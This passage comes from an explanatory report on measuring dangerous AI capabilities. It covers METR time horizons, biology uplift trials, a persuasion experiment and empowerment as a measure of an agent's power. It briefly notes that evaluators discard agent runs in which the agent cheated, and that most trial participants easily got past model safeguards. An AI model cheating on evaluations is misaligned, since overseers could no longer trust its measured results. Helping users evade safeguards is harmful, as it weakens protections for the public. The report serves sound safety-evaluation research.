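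The study is strong evidence that agents built on 2025 models could find serious weaknesses in a real, maintained network. Its exact ranking is less reliable, because the table compares single runs and the researchers who designed the scoring also built ARTEMIS, the agent that came second. The professionals' scores ranged from 25 to 111, so a different ten people might have moved ARTEMIS up or down several places. No one can repeat the test exactly with a newer model, because the researchers worked with IT staff to patch the vulnerabilities that participants found.

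### How METR calculates a time horizon

A score from The Last Ones can't be compared with a score from the Stanford study, because one counts steps and the other counts points for vulnerabilities. METR's time horizon instead puts tasks on a common scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four steps:

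1. *Collect tasks.* The suite covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the first version, the shortest tasks took a developer between 1 and 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, including 31 that take a person 8 hours or longer.
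2. *Time people on them.* METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long. For some tasks, METR relies on estimates.
3. *Run the agent.* The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, because counting those as successes would lengthen the horizon.
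4. *Fit a curve.* METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from ten hours to twenty. When t = h, the fraction is 1/2. For the 80% horizon, (t/h)^b must equal 1/4, so

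80% horizon = h / 4^(1/b)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and b = 1. Its 80% horizon is then 2/4 hours, or 30 minutes. On tasks that take a person 8 hours, its predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. If b were 0.5 and the 50% horizon were still 2 hours, success would fall more slowly with task length, and the 80% horizon would be only 7.5 minutes. An operator who needs reliable work should therefore use the 80% horizon, while a criminal who can easily retry may need only the 50% one.

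A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work for two hours without help. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be well above or below 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

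### What METR's tasks leave out

A person who knows a codebase well can fix a bug in it much faster than a new colleague can. METR's human testers lacked that kind of familiarity with their tasks, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need for familiar work. It recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

The tasks are also more clearly specified than most jobs. In one of the longest early tasks, the agent writes code that processes payments and avoids duplicates across currencies and time zones. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. The work is hard, but METR supplies a 3,000-word specification. At a real company, someone might first have to ask several departments for the rules and resolve contradictions between their answers.

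METR acknowledged such differences in its original paper. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the paper's statements that a program scores every task, none involve working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

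Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. His objection is a good reason not to equate a 12-hour horizon with a day and a half of professional work, but a much weaker reason not to compare two models on the same tasks. If one model can complete tasks ten times longer than another can, it is better at something, even if the tasks are tidier than real ones.

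The measurements also become unreliable when a model can do nearly everything in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, says that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on long tasks, there is little data to determine the upper end of the curve. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

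### The November 2026 update

METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which focuses on the skills needed for AI research and development. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

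At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year. METR's earlier figure was a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is about sevenfold a year. The new figure comes from a different set of tasks, so the difference is not clear evidence that progress has sped up.

Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If all the times are twice their true values, the horizon is also doubled, which would put the measured level about 3.6 months ahead of the true one. That error would not change the doubling time. But if people overestimate long tasks more than short ones, newer models will seem to be improving faster than they are, because the longest tasks affect their scores the most.

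The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

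Newer models are better at the first task, designing an evaluation. METR rated Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models from a year ago were "clearly below the bar". But there are only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Evaluation designs have no answer key, so METR needs experts to read each one, and the experts may disagree.

Training may be one reason for the gap, because developers can use reinforcement learning wherever a program can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures accelerated in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A trend on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence about when AI systems will be able to choose good research directions.

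### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have published data on how often agents complete tasks that the companies' employees give them. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam argues that these data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's results give task lengths of roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

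Some of this difference comes from how people measure the length of a task. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field might work up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR had in mind. A full tenfold difference would shrink the unexplained gap from 33–41 times to 3–4 times. The benchmark figures in his comparison are also estimated, using a rule of thumb that relates METR's horizons to Epoch's index of general capability. This rule may not hold for the newest models.

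Naam also claims that agents are improving at real work much more slowly than the forecasts predict. OpenAI's data give a more mixed picture. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for two lengths of research task, and METR's formula can convert these rates into rough time horizons. The calculation below treats every task in the shorter group as 2.8 hours long and every task in the longer group as 5.7 hours long.

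| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Calculated 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents improved greatly on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are only suggestive, because each curve is based on just two success rates, from tasks much longer than 16 minutes. Still, someone could use the same data to argue for fast or slow progress, depending on the success rate they chose.

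The kind of work matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A company that automated only the monitoring could get reliable help from an agent with a short average time horizon.

There are two further reasons to be cautious about data from inside companies. Employees choose which tasks to give an agent, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. If employees assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. The companies also collect and publish the data themselves, and they have a commercial interest in how capable their agents appear.

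Agents that often fail without help may still speed up research. If a person can check an agent's work in five minutes, even a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task may save a lot of time. In a separate study of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs explain much of it.

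Naam's objection matters more for some threat models than for others. It is a serious problem for anyone who uses METR's horizon to predict when AI systems will run AI research without people, since much of that work requires judgement. It matters less for a cyberattack, because an agent can usually check whether it has got into a machine. However, mistakes carry penalties in attacks on defended networks but not in The Last Ones or most of METR's tasks, so good results on those tests could still overstate how often an agent would succeed.

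## Uplift studies of what people can do with AI

An AI agent can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself because every step happens on computers. A language model cannot do physical lab work, such as growing cells, so in biology the danger depends largely on how much it helps a person who can. An *uplift study* measures this help by comparing people who have an AI system in addition to ordinary tools, such as a search engine, with people who have only the ordinary tools. *Uplift* is how much more the people with the AI achieve.

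A success by someone using AI means little without a comparison to people who don't use it. If a novice follows a chatbot's advice and grows some cells, the advice may have been essential, or the novice might have done just as well with a few videos. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, observe that testers who coax harmful text out of a model rarely check what a motivated person could have done with a web search. Uplift can also be negative, if bad advice misleads people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

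### How a randomised trial works

A randomised uplift trial has four main steps:

1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat model, such as novices with no laboratory training.
2. They assign each person at random to one of two groups. The control group gets ordinary tools, and the other group gets the same tools plus the AI.
3. Both groups attempt the same *proxy task*, a safe task that needs skills similar to those of the dangerous one.
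4. The researchers compare the groups on outcomes that they fixed before the trial began.

Researchers assign participants to groups at random because the keenest or most skilled might otherwise all choose the AI. Apart from access to the AI, the groups then differ only by chance, and statistical methods can estimate how large those chance differences are likely to be. Fixing the outcomes in advance prevents researchers from measuring many outcomes and reporting only the one that came out as they hoped.

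Keeping AI away from the control group is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now display AI-written answers, that participants can use a chatbot at home, and that those who know each other can share what they learned. All of these make the groups more alike, so the trial underestimates the uplift.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone. If the AI does as well alone as with a person, the person may only be passing on its answers. If it does much better alone, people are not using its full abilities, and uplift could grow as they learn to use it, even without a new model. This condition is practical for written answers and code, but not for laboratory work unless the AI can control the equipment.

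### Differences, ratios and synergy

Let H be the success rate of people without the AI, HAI the rate of people with it, and AI the rate of the AI alone. The simplest measure is the difference, HAI − H. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer two ratios:

- the *uplift ratio*, U = HAI / H
- the *synergy ratio*, S = HAI / max(H, AI)

In a hypothetical example, people succeed 10% of the time without the AI and 50% with it, while the AI alone succeeds 60% of the time. The AI raises people's success rate by 40 percentage points, and U is 50/10, or 5, but S is only 50/60, or 0.83. The AI helps people a great deal, but they would succeed more often if they copied its answers.

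U has no units, so researchers can use it to compare studies that score people in different ways. However, it becomes unstable when few people succeed unaided, as in the invented results below.

| Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Difference | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 6 points | 2.5 |
| 1 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 8 points | 5 |
| 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 10 points | Infinite |

If one fewer person in the control group succeeds by chance, the ratio can double or become infinite, while the difference changes by only 2 points. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a sign that the AI has given people an entirely new ability, which deserves the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense if nobody could do the task unaided, but a small control group can't show that. If the true unaided success rate were 5%, a group of eight people would have no successes about 66% of the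 time.

The ratio also doesn't show how many people succeed. Raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 gives the same U as raising it from 10% to 50%. Among 1,000 would-be attackers, the first change would add 0.04 successful attackers on average and the second would add 400. A report should therefore give both success rates along with the ratio.

### Early studies of written plans

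The first uplift studies in biology measured the quality of people's written work rather than their performance in a laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues list two from 2024. RAND, a research institute, had 15 teams plan biological attacks, and the plans made with AI scored slightly worse (U = 0.94). OpenAI gave 100 people research tasks related to creating a biological threat, and those with AI did slightly better (U = 1.15). Neither difference was statistically significant. With only four to six teams in each condition, RAND's study could have detected only a very large effect. Both studies used models that are now long out of date.

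Anthropic's later trials produced larger ratios. In one, people who drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. But the ratios varied considerably between trials. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was 2.1 and significant in one trial of this task but 1.5 and not significant in another. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists no sample sizes for these two trials, so readers can't tell how much of the variation was due to chance.

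### Novices in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps people with physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience each worked up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

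The five tasks imitated parts of *reverse genetics*, a procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure an amount of RNA. The virus was harmless, and participants did not use the materials from one task in the next, so nobody carried out the whole procedure. Hong and colleagues gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

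The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with network filters blocking AI tools and AI search summaries. The two groups worked in separate rooms. Four people in the internet-only group later reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment, so differences in training could not explain the result.

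The participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their samples did not. This mattered because Hong and colleagues changed some details during the study. For example, after the laboratory work they lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, because they had supplied too little DNA to reach the original amount. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one group.

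The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

| Outcome | Difference, AI minus internet (95% interval) | Uplift ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 4.2 points (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
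| Growing cells | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 points (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 6.3 points (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 points (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group, so the AI may have helped people get further even when they did not finish.

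To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. This is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but they had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

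### What the laboratory trial could not exclude

A small observed difference can hide a large real one when few people succeed. The size of the possible effect can be worked out from the group counts. The first step is to find a 95% interval for each group's success rate, using Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. Four successes in 77 give an interval from 2.0% to 12.6%. Five in 76 give an interval from 2.8% to 14.5%.

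The second step combines the two intervals into one for the difference:

upper limit = (5.2 − 6.6) + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) = 6.9 points

lower limit = (5.2 − 6.6) − √((5.2 − 2.0)² + (14.5 − 6.6)²) = −9.9 points

These match the limits Hong and colleagues published. If the true unaided rate was 6.6%, AI might have raised it to about 13.5%, which would double the number of novices who complete the core tasks. The trial therefore can't show that mid-2025 models gave novices no meaningful help.

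The result does count against the much larger effects people had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for AI to raise the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 points. In a survey, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected a gain of 15 points, from 12% to 27%. Both gains are well above the upper limit of 6.9 points.

The trial was less informative than planned because the tasks were too hard. The researchers assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble the DNA, but only about 18% did. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance (its *statistical power*) of detecting a real doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which would mean a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

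A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group for 90% power, using the one-sided 5% test that Hong and colleagues planned:

n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. For the planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, n is about 72, close to the number the researchers recruited. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed about 350 people in each group. At 156 hours per person, that would have taken around 110,000 hours of participants' time.

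### Novices answering biology questions

A study by researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger benefit on computer-based tasks. Ten people without a science background answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience did longer tasks, such as writing code. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

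The study assigned people to work with or without AI less rigorously than the laboratory trial did. The ten non-scientists alternated between the two instead of following a random order. This controls for differences between people but leaves more room for other influences, such as practice. The researchers also couldn't rule out secret chatbot use. They thought it unlikely because most of the people doing written tasks earned an hourly wage regardless of their score, though this may also have given them little reason to try hard.

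Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an *odds ratio*. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so the odds ratio exceeds the ratio of success rates whenever AI helps. The uplift ratio here, 17% divided by 5%, is about 3.4. The two ratios differ more at higher success rates. Going from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4 but the success rate by only 1.6.

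| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| A coding task involving DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-form virology design | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

The virology test has the highest ratio, but the coding task has by far the biggest difference. AI helped on all of the eight test sets except the long-form virology task. The researchers had given every participant the paper that task was based on, so the control group already had the most important information. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

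The AI-alone results suggest that most participants used the models poorly. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, but novices with AI scored only 25.3%, a synergy ratio of about 0.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The study attributes this advantage to working back and forth with the models on open-ended problems. But a few participants found questions from this exam posted online in full, which may explain some of the advantage.

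### Why the two biology studies differ

Both groups used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models can't explain much of the difference. Safeguards can't explain it either, because the laboratory group used models with the classifiers off, and 89.6% of the computer group's AI users reported no difficulty getting past safeguards.

One possible reason is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire through practice and demonstration. An example is knowing how healthy cells look under a microscope. A person also has to carry out a model's laboratory advice by hand, whereas they can submit its answer to an exam question unchanged. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

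The models also gave bad advice. In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quoted Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". When assembling DNA, participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but asked for the right ones no more often. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

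Novices may also have had trouble asking the right questions. Unlike people answering a written test, they had to spot and describe each problem themselves. They also had to recognise a poor answer. Some did not use the models fully, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. However, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The control groups also differed in how much feedback they got. The internet group in the laboratory had eight weeks to learn from its own failures. Someone searching for the answer to a difficult exam question doesn't get that kind of feedback, so their score may stay low, which would keep the uplift ratio high.

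These explanations lead to different predictions about newer models. A more accurate chatbot would change little if the main barrier was manual skill, but it could help novices much more if the main barrier was wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than those in the trial, so the trial's result is weak evidence that current models are equally unhelpful.

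### Persuasion measured in donations

Persuasion researchers can observe the behaviour they care about without endangering anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from AISI and the University of Oxford, measured whether AI could get people to give away real money. Participants had an online text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

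The human persuaders were 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The difference was 14.7 points (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but this ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points. Even if the AI's effect were exactly 21.3 points, the ratio could be as low as 1.8 or as high as 14.

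This experiment compares an AI with people, so it does not measure how much better the canvassers would do with AI help. But the AI's performance alone is the relevant figure for a fraudster who would let it run the whole conversation. A fraudster less persuasive than a professional canvasser would gain even more.

Three related experiments measured changes in people's political attitudes. The AI systems shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, on a 100-point scale of agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' results hardly changed. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at about the speed of a human writer. This limit cut the number of factual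 claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can send, and a test that allowed only short messages would not have revealed it.

When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers. This matters for propaganda meant to change how people vote next year, but not for fraud, where the money has already been taken. The stakes were also very low. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is easier than giving away savings, so the results are better evidence about small donations than about serious fraud.

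### Small samples and claims of safety

Small trials often miss real effects, so a result that is not statistically significant does not prove that an AI system is safe, though people commonly treat it as proof. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to choose the smallest effect that would be a safety concern and recruit enough people for 95% power to detect it. Their example is U = 5. By that standard, the laboratory trial is reassuring, because the interval for its main outcome ends at 2.62. But if 6.6% of novices succeed unaided, an AI system could raise that rate to 26% and still fall below the threshold. The threshold should depend on how many people might attempt the attack and how much damage each success could do.

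Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend *equivalence tests* for anyone who wants to claim that an AI makes little difference. Researchers state in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything that large in either direction. The laboratory trial's interval runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points, so it would pass with a margin of 10 points but fail with a margin of 5. The persuasion experiment with the slowed-down AI gives a much firmer null result, with a difference of 0.0 points from the coached debaters and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Such precision is easier to get from thousands of short conversations than from an eight-week laboratory trial.

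When larger samples are too expensive, researchers can learn more from each participant, for example by recording every step completed, as Hong and colleagues did. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should combine numerical results with observations of what participants did, rather than rely on traditional statistical significance. Observations can explain why people failed, as the transcripts did for DNA assembly, but they can't show how often the AI would make the difference between success and failure.

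### Volunteers, proxy tasks and outdated models

Volunteers may differ from attackers in ways that make a study overstate or understate what attackers could do. A terrorist might work for years, recruit a biologist or ignore safety rules, while participants in the laboratory trial had eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home. Real attackers would also have to buy materials and set up a laboratory without attracting attention, which the trial's participants did not have to do. Researchers can reduce these differences by recruiting people with various levels of skill and paying them for success, but they can't reproduce an attacker's motives.

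An average can also hide the few people whom AI helps a lot, and they matter most. If AI helps most novices very little but enables one in a hundred to succeed, a trial with 77 people in the AI group could easily include no such person. Hong and colleagues looked for types of participant who benefited more from AI and found none, but they could only check this for the cell-growing task because too few people completed the later ones.

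Proxy tasks raise a different problem, because someone who can produce a harmless virus might still be unable to produce a dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity, required expertise and time, then testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Researchers can check this method on pairs of safe tasks, but checking it directly on a weapon would require the experiment that the proxy was meant to avoid. The proposal's detailed example also sets a low minimum standard, accepting a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the real task. At that level, the proxy would explain only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the real task.

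Finally, models change faster than researchers can run trials. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using cheaper tests to predict the uplift from each new model:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from earlier uplift trials. Developers would run a new human trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold.

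This could work once there are enough trials to estimate the weights, but there are far too few now. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists only nine evaluations, which covered different tasks and often left out basic details such as the number of participants. The two biology studies also show how a prediction could fail. Models that greatly improved novices' answers to written questions had little measurable effect on whether they could complete the laboratory work. Predictions might be better if researchers collected the questions that novices asked during a laboratory trial, put them to each new model and had experts grade the answers. This would be quick to repeat, but it would not show how a novice would respond to the new advice.

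## Power as freedom of action

Uplift trials, cyber ranges and time horizons all depend on a list of tasks, so they can miss dangers that nobody thought to list. An alternative is to measure an agent's power as freedom of action, meaning the range of outcomes it can bring about, regardless of its goals. Someone with a car, a passport and savings has more freedom of action than someone without them, and an observer can tell this without knowing where either person wants to go. Similarly, a tester might measure how much a new permission widens an agent's options before deciding which harms to test for.

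### Ability and ableness

The political philosopher Peter Morriss distinguished between *ability* and *ableness* in a 1987 book on power. *Power to and power over* (2012) describes a person's ability as every outcome they could bring about if certain conditions occurred, and their ableness as the narrower set of outcomes they can bring about in their actual conditions. A surgeon stranded on an island without instruments has the ability to remove an appendix but not the ableness.

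An AI agent that can write convincing fraudulent emails has an ability, but it lacks the ableness to defraud anyone by email if its operator doesn't let it send any. Granting that permission changes the agent's ableness but not its ability, much as a new tool changes what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capabilities but not absolute ones. Ableness can also change when nobody alters the agent or its permissions. For example, if a company fixes a flaw in its mail server, every agent that could have exploited the flaw loses some ableness.

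In the philosophical literature on free will, Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* similarly distinguishes between abilities that a person can have without an opportunity to use them and abilities that work in a wide range of circumstances. An agent that can break into only one old type of router has a narrow ability, even if its operator has connected it to such a router. Disconnecting the agent removes the opportunity but doesn't make the ability narrower.

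Dowding (1990), in *Ableness and ability*, argues that Morriss's distinction between ableness and ability fails for a committee member whose vote decides the result. The philosopher Brian Barry had said that this voter has ableness but not ability. Dowding replies that the voter has neither, because the vote is decisive only through the chance arrangement of the other members' preferences. Each member instead has a resource that can be very effective under the right conditions. Dowding still thinks that a similar distinction matters when people judge power and liberty.

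His objection applies to AI agents that share decisions with people. Suppose an agent casts one of five votes on whether a bank releases a payment. It has the same permission every day, but its vote changes the result only when the other four split evenly. A list of permissions would not show how often that happens.

Morriss also warned against equating power with resources, which he called the vehicle fallacy. Dowding (2008) replies in *Power, Capability and Ableness* that this is not a fallacy if one measures resources relative to what others have. The power of money, for example, depends on how it is distributed. By the same reasoning, a tool that finds software flaws gives an attacker less power if the defenders have already used the same tool on their own software.

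### Empowerment in bits

A measure of freedom of action must do more than count an agent's available actions. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) begins with the board game Othello, where players discovered that having many moves available is generally an advantage. But an action's result can vary from one occasion to the next, and several actions can have the same result. For example, an agent with a thousand buttons that all ring the same bell has no more control than an agent with one of those buttons.

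Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat acting as a form of communication. The agent's choice of action is the message sent, and whatever its sensors register some steps later is the message received. If someone could work out from the later sensor reading which action the agent had chosen, the choice made a difference. *Mutual information* measures how much the reading reveals about the action, in bits:

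I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a, p(s|a) is the probability of sensor reading s after that action, and p(s) is the overall probability of that reading. The sum runs over all actions and readings. An action can also be a sequence of steps.

The result depends on how often the agent chooses each action. *Empowerment* is the highest value that any set of choice probabilities can give:

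empowerment = max I(A; S), over all possible p(a)

Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*. It describes what the situation would allow an agent that chose well, so it does not depend on the agent's goals.

An agent that can reliably choose between 2 distinct outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and one that can reliably choose among 8 has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of outcomes the agent can choose among. If an agent choosing between 2 outcomes gets the wrong one 10% of the time, its empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. At a 50% error rate, its choice has no effect on the outcome and its empowerment is zero.

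*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) illustrates the measure with a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up a passenger or drop one off. Its empowerment over three steps ranges from the equivalent of about 5 distinct outcomes to about 16. It is generally low in the corners, where walls block some moves, and high in the middle. The program was not told that the taxi's job is to collect passengers, but empowerment still rises near a waiting passenger, because the pick-up command has an effect there and does nothing elsewhere.

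The three-step limit matters in this example because a taxi four squares from the passenger is not counted as able to reach them. Similarly, a stolen password might give an agent few new options in its next step but many in its next twenty, so the evaluator has to look far enough ahead to see them.

The original definition of empowerment counts only effects that the agent can sense. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes it as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly" influence the world. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make a particular neuron in their brain fire but never perceives any result. A neurosurgeon would see that the person controls the neuron, but this control adds nothing to the person's empowerment. The restriction is reasonable for studying animals but is a problem for safety evaluators, because an agent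 that sends commands to a factory and never sees the results could cause an explosion without having any empowerment over the factory.

### When one action in a hundred is different

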